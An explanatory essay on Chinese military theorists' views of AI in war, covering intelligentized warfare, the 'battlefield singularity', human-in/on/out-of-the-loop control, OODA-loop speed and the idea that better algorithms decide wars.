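# The Battlefield Singularity and Chinese Strategic Thinking on General AI in War

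## How the Chinese military describes AI warfare

Theorists in China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), expect artificial intelligence (AI) to be central to fighting power in the next kind of war, which they call intelligentized warfare (智能化战争). The Chinese Communist Party, which controls the PLA, has taken up the idea. In October 2017 its leader, Xi Jinping, told the 19th Party congress that the PLA would "accelerate the development of military intelligentization". Some Chinese military writers expect this kind of war to reach a battlefield singularity (战场奇点), the point at which human thought can no longer keep pace with combat and machines must make the decisions. The official position is that people will remain decisive however good the machines become.

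English-language studies translate the Chinese term as either "intelligentized" or "intelligent" warfare. In *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, a survey for the American research organisation CNA, Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021) distinguish this kind of warfare from "military intelligentization" (军事智能化), which covers any military use of AI. They read 52 Chinese articles from the three years after Xi's speech and found no agreed definition of intelligentized warfare among PLA researchers. Most of the articles did not define the term.

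### Who writes about it

The same few institutions come up again and again in this literature.

- The Central Military Commission (CMC) is the Party body that commands the PLA. Xi chairs it, and according to ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026), only one general remained on it in October 2026.
- The Academy of Military Sciences (AMS) is the PLA's highest-level institute for military science, and its researchers wrote more than a quarter of the articles in the CNA survey.
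- The National Defense University (NDU) educates senior officers and employs strategists such as Li Minghai, whose essays recur in foreign studies of the subject.
- The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) trains the PLA's engineers and scientists and does research in computing.
- PLA Daily (解放军报) is the CMC's official newspaper. Beside news from the units it prints theoretical essays by officers, and such an essay gives its author's view, which may or may not be PLA policy.
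- Civilian university scholars write about military AI in academic journals, from outside the military hierarchy.

PLA Daily supplied 69 percent of the articles that Pollpeter and Kerrigan read. These are newspaper essays with little engineering detail, and they describe what officers imagine more than what the PLA has in service.

### Mechanized, informatized, intelligentized

PLA theorists divide modern war into three stages and name each after whatever gives an army its edge.

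In mechanized warfare (机械化战争), armies gain an advantage from machines that do the work of human strength. They compete on the range and mobility of their vehicles, ships and aircraft, and on the destructive power of their ammunition. A tank, for example, is valuable mostly for its engine, armour and gun. The PLA adopted mechanization as a goal in the 1950s, according to a 2020 essay by Xu Qiliang, then a vice chairman of the CMC. Pekingnology, a newsletter on Chinese politics, translated the essay in its issue *Once-in-a-generation change in PLA guidelines*. The defence ministry did not declare the goal "basically" accomplished until November 2020.

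Informatized warfare (信息化战争), which Xu dates as a PLA goal to the 1990s, is war organised around networks, sensors and precision weapons. An army at this stage tries to collect information and deny it to the enemy, and a weapon's value depends heavily on the network supporting it. PLA Daily's *陆军防空兵装上“空中之眼”* (2026) ("Army Air Defence Gets an 'Eye in the Sky'") describes a typical case. As an Army missile unit drove to its firing position in the desert for a live-fire exercise, an Air Force early-warning aircraft patrolled overhead and sent back real-time data on the air situation. With such data, a missile crew can learn of aircraft that its own radar cannot detect.

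The same missile unit and aircraft would be an example of intelligentized warfare if software sorted the incoming data, ranked the threats and gave the commander a firing plan. Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University, called for something similar in the journal *China Military Science* in 2026. According to the Ukrainian news report *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах* (Sizov, 2026), Zhu wanted algorithms to draw up optimal plans and AI to automate decisions in real time. Scholars from Zhu's university and from NUDT made a more cautious proposal in the same journal, that algorithms should help commanders process information and develop their own plans.

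An informatized command system, the previous stage, gathers and passes on information so that a person can decide, while in an intelligentized one AI takes over some of the work that the person used to do. *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, Iida's study from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, cites a 2020 PLA Daily article in which Xu Chunlei and two co-authors called the older systems external tools of the human brain and the coming ones an extension of it. Chinese writers usually name data, algorithms and computing power as the ingredients of the new stage. Of the 52 articles in the CNA survey, 31 discussed at least one of them.

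The stages overlap. In Xu Qiliang's formula, mechanization is the base, informatization is the leading element and intelligentization is the direction of development, and the PLA is supposed to pursue all three together. A PLA Daily article of December 2020 described all three as present in the Syrian war, where pickup trucks and homemade rockets were used alongside stealth aircraft and cruise missiles. A single vehicle can also belong to more than one stage. *New Tanks Mark PLA Army's Integration of System Warfare* (Camarena, 2026) treats the arrival of the PLA's ZTZ-99B tank as a sign that "system warfare", in which many weapons fight as one connected whole, has reached the tactical level.

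Wang Huaimin of NUDT argues in *机械化信息化智能化融合发展的内在逻辑* ("The Internal Logic of Integrating Mechanization, Informatization and Intelligentization") that each stage produces the technology that ends it (王, 2024). In his account, the mechanized age produced the computer, which broke through the limits of mechanization, and the information age then produced AI, which he expects to do the same to informatization.

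The Chinese government has been careful in describing the PLA's progress towards AI warfare. The State Council Information Office's 2019 defence white paper, *China's National Defense in the New Era*, described intelligentized warfare as "on the horizon". In November 2020 Wu Zhizhong, a researcher at AMS, wrote that the PLA's intelligent development had only just started and that its mechanization and informatization were still insufficient. In July 2026 Xi told a Politburo study session that the PLA should "gradually build an intelligent military system" (Varma, 2026, *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military*). Zhang (张, 2026) was blunter in the PLA Daily article *在智能化赛道上奋勇争先* ("Striving to Lead on the Intelligentized Track"), complaining in November that some units had received their new equipment but were using intelligent platforms with the habits of mechanized war.

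### The OODA loop

Chinese and Western writers both use the OODA loop, a model from the American air force officer John Boyd, to describe the effect of AI on combat. The model treats fighting as a cycle of four steps: observe, orient, decide and act. The side that completes the cycle faster can change the situation before the opponent has made sense of it, so the opponent bases its decisions on a situation that no longer exists.

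An air-defence unit illustrates the steps. PLA Daily's *阵地分散部署 火力多点抗击* (2026) ("Dispersed Positions, Fire from Many Points") reported on an Air Force exercise in which a radar vehicle hid alone in the hills while several launch vehicles took up separate positions some kilometres away. Data links gave all of them the same picture of the sky. Suppose such a unit's radar picks up an unknown aircraft.

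1. Observe: the radar measures where the aircraft is and how fast it is moving.
2. Orient: the crew works out what it is (a fighter, an airliner, a decoy) and where it is probably going.
3. Decide: an officer chooses whether to fire, and from which launcher.
4. Act: the launcher fires, and the radar watches for the result, which starts the cycle again.

The radar and the missile are already fast, so most of the delay in the OODA loop comes from the people who orient and decide, and it grows as more sensors send data. Dong Jianmin, one of the writers in Iida's survey, argued in 2019 that human brains and senses cannot absorb so much rapidly changing information, so a commander who decides unaided will decide too late. Sheng Fei, Liang Haimin and Song Zhifeng made a similar case in *把握作战体系智能化演进特征* ("Grasping the Features of the Combat System's Evolution Towards Intelligence"), a PLA Daily essay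 published on China Military Online in November 2026. They wrote that networks now deliver masses of data in real time but people still process much of it by hand, and that AI inside the loop would remove that bottleneck.

A related term is the kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to hitting it. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 articles from 16 PLA-related journals and newspapers in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, written for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They concluded that the PLA intends to use AI to strengthen its kill chains, mainly by connecting their parts better. They also found that many PLA decision-makers were beginning to recognise that this integration could create new weaknesses an enemy could exploit.

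### In, on and out of the loop

AI can speed up the loop while leaving people with very different amounts of control over it, even when the same air-defence unit faces the same unknown aircraft.

With a human in the loop (人在环内), software may identify an aircraft as hostile and recommend a launcher, but nothing fires until an officer approves. If a second aircraft appears, the officer must approve again.

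With a human on the loop (人在环上), the software selects the target and fires by itself, while an officer supervises and can stop it. How useful this power is depends on how much time the officer has. If the system fires ten seconds after detection, the officer has ten seconds to notice a mistake, understand it and intervene.

With a human out of the loop (人在环外), the officer sets the unit's rules in advance, such as which part of the sky it covers and what counts as a target, and switches it on. The system then runs the whole cycle without human involvement.

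Sheng, Liang and Song expect combat systems to move through these arrangements in this order, though they write only that the last "may" come eventually. The phrase "human control" needs care in their essay on China Military Online. They insist on final human control, but they also want to spread decisions across a great many "micro-decision centres" that act by themselves within preset rules. These aims are compatible because they see the human as the designer of the rules and the final arbiter. They also want checkpoints for human review, and a mechanism that hands a case to a person when the system's confidence is low. On their account, our officer could therefore be in control of the unit without having any part in a particular launch.

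Other PLA writers have divided the scale into more levels. The PLA Daily article of December 2020 listed five modes for unmanned vehicles: direct human operation, human assistance, human authorization, full autonomy, and finally machine self-adaptation.

In a 2019 PLA Daily essay that Iida summarises, Yuan Yun and two colleagues at AMS argued that the division of authority between people and AI should depend on the level of command. At the tactical level, including air and missile defence, they would give command authority to AI because human reactions are too slow. They made exceptions for politically sensitive cases, special objectives and complex environments, so an officer would presumably keep direct command of an air-defence unit beside a busy civilian air route. At the campaign level, where staffs plan operations and allocate forces, AI could take over part of the authority. At the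 strategic level, people would keep the decisions on when to start and end combat and on weapons that can cause mass casualties.

### Narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence

This requires only narrow AI, not a machine that thinks like a person. Narrow AI, such as software that tells a fighter from an airliner on a radar screen, does one task or a small family of tasks and is useless for anything else. It can still be far better at its task than any human, as chess programs are.

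Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. An AGI that ran an air-defence unit could also plan the wider air campaign and draft the ceasefire. The usual Chinese term, 通用人工智能, can also mean general-purpose AI, a weaker idea that covers any system with many uses. This includes large language models, whether or not they match people at most tasks. Superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

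Iida found PLA theorists divided over whether intelligentized warfare is a higher form of informatized warfare or a revolution against it, and thought one reason was that they disagree about how far and how fast AI will develop. Theorists will tend to see continuity if they expect AI to remain an aid to human intelligence, and a different kind of war if they expect it to replace or surpass human intelligence fairly soon.

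### Four positions

The most radical position is that machines will take over combat decisions. Pollpeter and Kerrigan found a minority of writers who expect machines to eventually replace people completely, because they think future war will be too fast and complex for humans. The idea of a battlefield singularity belongs to this line of thought.

Other writers hold that the quality of algorithms decides wars. In their view, the side with better algorithms predicts the battle sooner and more accurately. In the November 2026 essay, Zhang wrote of algorithms becoming the "key to victory" (制胜之钥).

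Most of the writers in the CNA survey take the official view that people remain decisive, though they do not reject AI. Cooperation between humans and machines was among the most common themes, appearing in 34 of the 52 articles. They usually describe people in command, especially at the strategic level, with looser control over machines at the tactical level.

The remaining position holds that AGI would be a break with all earlier technology. Gunpowder, the steam engine and the computer changed what soldiers could do, but people still did the thinking, which AGI could also do. Li Minghai of NDU came close to this view in 2019, suggesting that advances in neural networks might give AI a deeper self-awareness and let it make strategic decisions with no human involved.

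One writer can hold several of these positions at once. Li's suggestion comes from a PLA Daily essay of 15 January 2019. Pollpeter and Kerrigan cite the same essay both for the view that war is a contest of algorithms and for the view that machines cannot replace human creativity.

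## The battlefield singularity: war faster than human thought

The phrase "battlefield singularity" reached English-language readers through Elsa Kania, an American analyst of the PLA. In *Battlefield Singularity*, Kania (2017) attributed the idea to "certain PLA thinkers". The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank, published the report on 28 November 2017. Kania summarised Chinese writing and drew her own conclusions from it in the same few pages, so the two are easy to confuse.

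### The article behind the phrase

Kania's explanation of the idea has three footnotes (91 to 93), all citing the same article. Chen Hanghui of the PLA's Nanjing Army Command College published "Artificial Intelligence: Disruptively Changing the Rules of the Game" on China Military Online on 18 March 2016. Kania's phrase "certain PLA thinkers" therefore refers to only one thinker, at least for the word "singularity". Kania's earlier essay, *China's Quest for an AI Revolution in Warfare* (2017), also uses the plural in the text but cites only Chen in the note.

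In Kania's paraphrase, Chen argued that AI, together with a closer integration of people and machines, would speed up decisions and operations until the human mind could not keep pace. Armies would then reorganize, with intelligent machines doing most of the fighting and people remaining as planners, administrators and commanders. Between these two claims, Kania writes that commanders would move from being in the loop to being on the loop but keep the ultimate authority to decide. That sentence has no footnote of its own but probably also follows Chen.

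Kania gives only one Chinese word for the idea, 奇点 ("singularity"). The longer 战场奇点 corresponds to her English phrase "battlefield singularity", but her report gives no evidence that Chen or anyone else in the PLA used it as a set term.

The word "singularity" was already fashionable when Chen used it. A 2016 essay in the Chinese science journal 科技导报, *奇点降临* ("The Singularity Arrives"), complained that people had been hyping it for several years. They generally meant the moment when AI matches human intelligence in every respect and then surpasses it. The essayist preferred a stricter definition, the moment when a computer can design a better computer than itself, after which machines improve without much human help.

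The battlefield singularity could come long before AGI, or without it, because machines only need to decide faster than people. A missile-defence computer can do this without being more intelligent than its crew.

### What Kania added

Kania first used the phrase in early 2017, in *The Next U.S.-China Arms Race* in The National Interest, where she defined it as the point at which "the rapidity of reactions required exceeds human capabilities". She developed the idea considerably in her November report. For her claim about AI accelerating the OODA loop, and perhaps eventually supplanting human judgement on the battlefield, she cites Boyd and no Chinese author. For the more general point that the need for speed could make armies rely on AI for decisions, she cites a second Chinese source, an article by Guo Ruobing and Si Guangya in the journal *China Military Science* (July 2016).

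Kania also suggested that a human in the loop might become a liability. In *China's Quest*, the idea is clearly her own, and she raises it while asking whether the American emphasis on human intuition and ingenuity could survive in a war at machine speed. In *AlphaGo and Beyond* (Kania, 2017), it comes directly after a sentence about what PLA thinkers anticipate, so a reader could easily attribute it to them.

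Kania's boldest addition was to suggest that the PLA might be less averse than the American military to taking people out of the loop altogether. Chen, by Kania's account, had gone only as far as a human on the loop. She based her suggestion mostly on the PLA's habits of command. Senior PLA officers tend to keep decisions to themselves and distrust subordinates, and information technology has made this worse by letting them bypass intermediate levels and direct small units themselves, a practice known as skip-echelon command (越级指挥). Such commanders might welcome AI as a way to avoid depending on unreliable people.

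Kania saw that the same habit could have the opposite effect, because a general who will not delegate to a captain may not want to delegate to a program either. So she thought a rapid move to full autonomy was unlikely. She also doubted that the PLA had reached any consensus on the question.

### AlphaGo and the commander

Chen's article appeared three days after a computer beat one of the world's best Go players. AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, played Lee Sedol of South Korea in Seoul from 9 to 15 March 2016 and won four games to one.

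Machines had already won at other board games. IBM's Deep Blue defeated the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and *人机对战再掀人工智能热议* (2016) ("Man-Machine Match Revives the AI Debate"), in the same science journal, describes a Chinese computer that narrowly beat five grandmasters of Chinese chess in 2006. Go seemed harder for machines because it has far more variations than chess and intuition and insight can decide a game. Two of China's best-known players, Nie Weiping and Ke Jie, had publicly predicted that Lee would win easily.

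AlphaGo had learned from the games of human experts and then by playing against itself. One kind of neural network judged board positions and another selected moves. Together they found tactics that no human player had thought of, which impressed military observers as much as the score did. If a program could discover new ways to play a game that people had studied for centuries, it might also discover new ways to fight.

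The PLA reacted within weeks. On 2 April *China Military Science* published a summary of a workshop on the match and its implications for military command, with participants from AMS, NDU and NUDT. Other early meetings included AI specialists such as Major General Li Deyi, of a research institute under the CMC's Equipment Development Department. In August the CMC's Joint Staff Department called on the PLA to use the "tremendous potential" of AI in operational command, planning and decision support. The PLA usually draws its lessons from foreign wars, but in this case, as Kania remarked, it had learned from a game.

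In June 2017, shortly after AlphaGo had also beaten Ke Jie, Chen Yufei and Zhou Tao wrote in PLA Daily that the Go board was like a battlefield and the player like a commander planning a campaign against a powerful army. They asked in their title whether AI could replace commanders. Yuan Yi, a researcher at AMS, had asked in January whether AI would command future wars.

The Go match weakened one objection to machine command, that command requires intuition, which computers lack. But it was a poor guide to war in other ways, because both Go players see the whole board and the rules never change, while a commander works from partial reports that the enemy tries to falsify.

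AlphaGo's success was no evidence about speed, because Go players take turns and thinking faster does not earn an extra move. It gives a reason to let machines advise commanders, or even replace them, because machines may make better decisions. The battlefield singularity, however, is about machines making decisions faster than humans can.

Some of the PLA's interest in speed came from Deep Green, a project run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, in the mid-2000s. Its designers wanted software that would generate courses of action and predict their outcomes, so that a commander could decide before the enemy could. Hu Xiaofeng, a major general and war-gaming specialist at NDU, analysed the project at length in a July 2016 lecture.

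Some in the PLA did not share the excitement about AI. In September 2017 Li Renbo and Huang Jin published "Cool Thinking on Hot Artificial Intelligence" on China Military Online. Kania cites it for the view that AI is not all-powerful and that the PLA should apply it where there is a real military need.

### The argument step by step

The argument begins with one side using AI to shorten its OODA loop. An essay in PLA Daily (2021) put the length of the cycle at about three days in the Gulf War of 1991, three hours in Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001 and 10 minutes in Iraq in 2003. By the 2020 fighting over Nagorno-Karabakh, drones that could both find and strike a target had made the cycle almost instantaneous.

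By these figures, the cycle became more than four hundred times shorter between 1991 and 2003, but the figures probably do not all measure the same thing. Three days sounds like the time a headquarters needs to plan a round of air strikes, while a drone that hits what it finds completes a cycle for a single target.

The other side then has to match the pace. An essay in PLA Daily (2020) called this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side has reason to race even though both would be safer if neither did. According to the essay, military AI may still be fragile and unpredictable, but the great powers will take the risk because none dares to fall behind.

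Once both sides have automated most of the loop, human review becomes its slowest part. Suppose a loop takes 60 seconds, of which machines use 45 and a person uses 15, or a quarter of the time. If better software cuts the machines' share to five seconds, the loop takes 20 seconds and the person accounts for three quarters of it. However fast the machines become, the loop cannot take less than 15 seconds while the person still checks every case.

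An army that wants to go faster must therefore let the system act without waiting for approval, which moves people from "in the loop" to "on the loop". A Chinese defence-industry expert whom Kania cites says that "OODA 2.0", in which machines gather information and help to analyse it and decide, has already arrived, and that AI will bring "OODA 3.0".

The argument ends with the army Chen describes, in which machines are the main fighters. The earlier steps don't require going that far, because an army could let machines make the decisions that no person can make in time and still have soldiers do much of the fighting.

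In *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义* ("The Impact of AI Technology on the Form of War and Its Strategic Significance"), Jia Zifang and Wang Dong (2020), two civilian scholars in Beijing, accepted that AI speeds up Boyd's cycle but rejected the rest of the singularity argument. They described current AI as a tool that processes data according to explicit rules. In their view, it makes individual weapons more capable and lets forces fight as decentralised networks, but the result is still informatized war with intelligent units added. They also expected nuclear deterrence between the great powers to remain stable.

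The 2020 essayist in PLA Daily was far less calm and came close to Chen's prediction. As AI spreads from tactics to strategy, the essayist wrote, human supervision may weaken greatly or disappear. On a fully automated battlefield, AI would lock onto targets from missile silos to aircraft carriers as soon as war broke out. The opponent would have less time to respond, both sides would be more tempted to strike first, and a misjudgement by an automated strategic system could be devastating. The essayist lists all of these as dangers, which suggests that a PLA writer who predicts that machines will take over may be hoping to prevent it.

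### Volume and deadline

The claim that people cannot keep up has two meanings, which a small example can distinguish. The numbers in it are hypothetical.

An operator at an air-defence post checks every radar contact before anything fires, and needs 15 seconds for each. If a new contact appears every 20 seconds, the operator can keep up, with five seconds to spare each time.

Now suppose a contact appears every five seconds. In ten minutes 120 arrive, of which the operator handles 40 and 80 wait. Even if no more came, clearing the backlog would take another 20 minutes. The backlog grows because there is three times as much work as one person can do, even though the operator is no slower than before and has made no mistakes. Three operators would just keep up, and a fourth would give them some slack.

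If a missile arrives 10 seconds after the radar detects it and an operator needs 15 seconds to finish the check, the operator will finish five seconds after impact. Adding operators would not help, because each would need the same 15 seconds.

Having too many contacts to handle and having too little time to handle each one are different problems, but they can look alike to an operator. Suppose a missile appears every five seconds, each takes a minute to arrive, and an operator needs 15 seconds to deal with one. An operator working alone and taking them in order clears the first five in time but is late for the sixth. The missiles seem too fast, but three operators would clear every one with 45 seconds to spare.

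Defenders facing a deadline have fewer options. They can try to detect the missile earlier. If it flies at one kilometre a second, a radar that detects it 10 kilometres away gives 10 seconds of warning, and one that detects it 30 kilometres away gives 30. They can also let software do part of the check. If that cuts the operator's share to five seconds, the operator can finish before a missile that arrives in 10 seconds, but not before one that arrives in four. If neither measure gains enough time, somebody has to authorise the system in advance to fire by itself, or accept the hit.

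Moving the operator from "in the loop" to "on the loop" does not restore human control in that case, because spotting the machine's mistake would also take about 15 seconds. The operator could still switch the system off after its first mistake, which might prevent another.

Chinese writers often do not separate the claim about data volume from the claim about deadlines. The 2021 essayist in PLA Daily, for example, called decisions that rest on a commander's experience alone "slow-witted and sluggish" (愚钝迟缓) in the face of masses of rapidly changing data, which is mainly a complaint about volume. The essayist then wrote that time in combat is shrinking sharply and that opportunities vanish almost at once, which is about deadlines. Kania's first definition, with its "rapidity of reactions", is also about deadlines. Her later wording, that human cognition cannot "keep pace", could mean either.

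An army has to let machines decide only when decisions are needed faster than people can make them. If the problem is too much data, the army can hire more analysts or buy software to sort it, and people can still make the decisions. PLA writers offer plenty of evidence that officers have more information than they can handle, but this does little to show that a battlefield singularity is coming.

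The time available for a decision also varies greatly by task. Air defence and ship-borne missile defence already rely heavily on automation, as Kania pointed out, because some threats leave too little time for a human response. A staff planning a campaign has days or weeks. Machines may already have taken over some kinds of missile defence and may never take over the decision to start a war, so the word "singularity" is misleading if it suggests that war as a whole will pass to them at a single moment.

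### The idea in 2026

PLA writers still start from the limits of the human brain. Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng (2026) do this in *理解把握智能化战争认知方式变革* ("Understanding and Grasping the Change in Modes of Cognition in Intelligentized War"), a theoretical essay in PLA Daily on 24 November. They write that in traditional command, reports travel up the chain and one commander at the top puts them together. A staff only slightly extends that one person's experience. When there is more information than a human brain can process, the commander's judgement becomes noticeably less accurate.

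Their answer is to divide the work between people and machines, under the slogan 人脑定性、机器定量, roughly "the human brain judges quality, the machine measures quantity". Algorithms would compare data from across the battlefield within seconds or milliseconds and build a picture that no person could produce alone. They might, for example, identify an enemy commander's personal habits from a mass of intercepted communications. This would free people for strategic judgement, weighing values and creative thinking.

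Zhang and Meng think that commanders, who used to have too little information, now have far more than they can use. The machine should therefore filter information as well as collect it, and pass on a short, ranked list of findings instead of raw data. At the air-defence post, such software would discard flocks of birds and airliners and list the most dangerous contacts first. One operator might then be able to handle a contact every five seconds.

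This deals with volume, but Zhang and Meng have less to offer on deadlines, though they do see that time is short. They advise commanders to choose a satisfactory plan instead of searching for the best one, which may change during the search. The machine would draw up several plans to choose from, with estimates of their chances and costs. They also expect AI to work on the stages of the cycle in parallel and to give early warning by predicting what the enemy will do. A good prediction, like a longer-range radar, would give commanders more time to respond, but only to attacks that the software predicted.

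They do not say what should happen when there is no time for a person to choose. They want soldiers, drones and command posts to form a network of "cognitive nodes", each able to observe, assess threats and judge the situation without waiting for orders, so that the others can carry on if an attack disables the headquarters. They leave open whether a drone in this network may also fire without orders. They also expect the machine to sometimes recommend the exact opposite of the commander's intuition, but give no rule for which to follow.

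Their division of labour is fairly typical of PLA writing. Iida found that theorists expected it to become normal for officers and AI to make decisions together, each making up for the other's weaknesses. This division also fits the official line that people must stay in charge. The defence ministry's spokesman, Jiang Bin, restated that line in March 2026 when he criticised the American military for letting algorithms hold the power of life and death.

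The word "singularity" does not occur in Zhang and Meng's article. Nobody seems to have counted how often PLA authors use it. A few searches for the full phrase 战场奇点 found no PLA text containing it, which weakly suggests that the phrase is rare. American writers have continued to use the word. In *Hyperwar*, an extract from the book *Four Battlegrounds*, Scharre uses "singularity" for the point at which AI changes tactics so much that people can no longer keep up. "Hyperwar" is an American name for war at that speed. Scharre had also written the preface to Kania's report.

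## Intelligence superiority: the claim that better algorithms decide wars

The battlefield singularity is mainly a claim about speed. PLA writers also claim that the side whose machines understand the battle better will win. They call this advantage 制智权, or "intelligence superiority". The characters mean control (制), intelligence (智) and power (权). Intelligence here means mental ability. Chinese uses a different word, 情报, for the information that spies and satellites collect.

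### From command of the sea to command of intelligence

The term is related to 制海权 (command of the sea), 制空权 (command of the air) and 制信息权 (information superiority). A navy that commands the sea can sail its ships where they need to go and prevent the enemy from doing the same, without having to occupy the sea. Information superiority likewise involves both collecting information and denying it to the enemy.

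In *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare*, Puranen and Kukkola (2025) compared Chinese and Russian military writing and found that Chinese theorists associate each form of war with a different kind of superiority. In mechanized war, it was superiority in firepower and manoeuvre, together with control of land, sea and air. In informatized war, it was superiority in information. Information remains the foundation in intelligentized war, but an army must also act on it faster than its opponent while disrupting the opponent's thinking.

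Chinese writers disagree about which of the older struggles for control will remain important. In Iida's survey, Liu Haimin and Guo Qiucheng (2019) expected the main struggles to shift from information, the sea and the air to intelligence, space and networks. Two months later, Xu Yan and Fu Wanjuan kept the physical struggles and added "virtual" ones over information, the electromagnetic spectrum, cyberspace and psychology, but did not list intelligence separately.

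The analogy with the sea is weak in one respect, because people can see whose ships are sailing but can't tell whose algorithms are better before combat. Even combat may not settle it, since the winner may have won for other reasons. If "intelligence superiority" just means whatever the winner had, then it decides wars by definition. The claim is meaningful only with an account of what the superiority consists of.

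### Machines, teams or the enemy's mind

In *打造未来作战优势链路* ("Building a Winning Chain for Future Operations"), a 2020 essay in PLA Daily, Li Wei and Zhao Zipeng call 制智权 the "key support" for victory. They don't formally define it, but they list the advantages an army should build: data, computing power, algorithms and control of weapons. They write that informatized war had people in the loop, while intelligentized war has "data in the loop". They want machines to process sensor data with some help from analysts, the reverse of the current arrangement. The aim is to run the OODA loop so well that the enemy is stuck repeating its first two steps, observing and orienting.

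In 2018, Ren Zehua and Jing Bing of the PLA's Army Infantry College, whom Iida also cites, described intelligentized warfare as centred on "collaborative intelligence" (协同智能) between people and machines. They expected the resulting superiority to improve both decisions and actions. Zhang and Meng take a similar view in their November 2026 essay. They write that the advantage now depends on whose system of cognition, which includes the commander, is more advanced and adaptable, rather than on whose experience is richer.

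Dong Jianmin thinks the aim in war is to control the enemy's mind. The title of Dong's February 2019 article, in Iida's translation, predicts wars to "capture the dominance of intelligence". In June Dong wrote of "cognitive supremacy", which an army would win by analysing the enemy's decisions in real time, taking control of its command centre through computer code and ultimately controlling its thoughts. No known technology can control an enemy's thoughts, but feeding a commander false information is an old practice, and AI could make it cheaper and more precise. In *New Tech, New Concepts*, Takagi, a Japanese colonel, interprets the whole Chinese concept of intelligentized warfare as aimed at the enemy's mind. Takagi thinks Beijing intends to use it to take control of Taiwan without a conventional war, and complains that few foreign studies look at the cognitive side.

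In the Chinese works that Puranen and Kukkola cite, superiority comes from a combination of better algorithms, more and better data, and harassing the human part of the enemy's system.

Which of two armies has intelligence superiority can depend on the definition used. Suppose Army A has the more accurate target-recognition software. Army B has older software, but its crews have trained with it for years and catch most of its mistakes. B also has good jammers, which fill A's screens with false aircraft. Li and Zhao would probably say that A is ahead, while Ren and Jing would probably favour B, as would Dong. These writers would also spend a defence budget differently, since computing centres do little to train crews or build jammers.

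### "Algorithmic warfare" in Chinese

Chinese writers use several loose terms for a war of algorithms. *A Smarter Battlefield?* (Eastwood 2019) lists the "algorithm game" (算法博弈) among the concepts that PLA theorists hoped to use to gain a cognitive advantage and reduce the fog of war. Iida quotes Li Fenglei, an engineer at a state missile company, who uses 算法致胜, literally "winning through algorithms".

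Li Minghai of NDU went further, according to The Washington Times (2019), and wanted to shift the emphasis in war from "systems confrontation" to "algorithms competition". Systems confrontation is the standard PLA picture of informatized war, in which each side tries to paralyse the other's network by hitting its radars, command posts and data links. Algorithms competition puts more weight on the quality of the software inside the network.

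Others use the idea more narrowly. *科学认识智能化网电空间作战* ("A Scientific Understanding of Intelligentized Cyber-Electromagnetic Operations"; Zhao Guolin, Liang Nianfeng and Zhou Guangtao, 2020), published in the same issue of PLA Daily as Li and Zhao's essay, lists "algorithmic operations" (算法作战) as one capability to develop, alongside unmanned and cognitive operations. "Algorithmic warfare" can therefore mean the whole of future war or one specialised branch of it. The Pentagon has used the phrase too, establishing Project Maven in 2017 as the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team.

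### Better choices from the same weapons

The case for an algorithmic advantage starts with data. Zhao, Liang and Zhou give the example of finding a stealth aircraft that keeps its own radar and radio switched off. Radio stations, television transmitters and satellites fill the sky with signals, which an aircraft disturbs as it flies through them. In peacetime the PLA would record these signals until it knew their normal pattern over an area. In wartime software would compare the current pattern with the recorded one, discard any differences that known civilian sources explain, and flag the rest as possible intruders.

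Detecting an aircraft requires a long series of recordings, enough computing power to compare many signals at once, and an algorithm that can tell an aircraft from a storm. An army that lacks any one of these will fail to detect the aircraft, however good its missiles are.

Li and Zhao expect algorithms to improve decisions as well as detection. Software would connect seemingly unrelated events in ways that staff officers could not by logical reasoning. It would also train in simulated battles until it went from "childish" to "mature".

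The PLA has at least been trying to buy such tools. *China's Military AI Wish List*, by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, examined thousands of its published requests for bids from 2023 and 2024 and found requests for AI decision support, tools to improve sensors, and algorithms that merge data from different sources. The PLA's current capabilities may fall short of what it requested.

Better choices then make an army's existing weapons more valuable. According to an essay on precision strikes in PLA Daily (2021), algorithms will improve every stage of the kill chain, from finding the target to assessing the damage. The essay cites the American discovery of Osama bin Laden in 2011, which it credits to big-data analysis. This is a poor example because American accounts mostly credit a long search for his courier.

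A hypothetical army has 100 missiles. Half of them go to decoys or empty positions, and 80 percent of the rest destroy what they hit, so the army destroys 40 targets. If better software cuts the wasted share to a quarter, 75 missiles go to real targets and destroy 60. With the old software, the army would need 150 missiles to destroy that many. The army can also install the new software everywhere at little cost.

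Better algorithms can decide a war between forces that are otherwise fairly equal, but a large enough difference in numbers can outweigh them. In the same example, software that never chose a wrong target would still destroy only 80 targets, and an enemy with 200 missiles and the old software would destroy just as many. If Jia and Wang are right that AI will leave nuclear deterrence stable, a country with better algorithms could also still not dare to press its advantage against a nuclear-armed enemy.

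### Learning during the war

Sheng, Liang and Song take this claim furthest in their essay of 12 November 2026. They write that a traditional combat system hardly changed once an army had built it, so the balance of strength was largely set before the fighting started. They call this "preset capability" (能力预设) and expect "evolving capability" (能力进化) to replace it. A force would keep collecting data in combat, use it to update its algorithms and check the new versions in simulation. As a war goes on, they argue, the strong get stronger and the weak get weaker, and the side that evolves faster benefits.

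Software does have an advantage over people in spreading lessons. When a pilot survives an ambush, other pilots have to hear about it and practise before they can benefit, while an update can carry the lesson to a whole fleet of drones at once. Zhang and Meng imagine a similar system for commanders, with a shared store of data from past wars, exercises and peacetime missions, so that the art of command would no longer depend on "a few military geniuses". During a war, the system would correct its models whenever new facts contradicted them.

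Sheng, Liang and Song claim both that the strong get stronger and that the faster learner gains, but these claims can conflict. Suppose one army starts with a fighting strength of 100 and improves by 2 percent a week, while its opponent starts at 80 and improves by 4 percent. After *t* weeks their strengths are 100 × 1.02ᵗ and 80 × 1.04ᵗ, so the opponent draws ahead in the twelfth week. The first army would still be stronger at the end of a ten-week war, but not at the end of one lasting twelve weeks or more.

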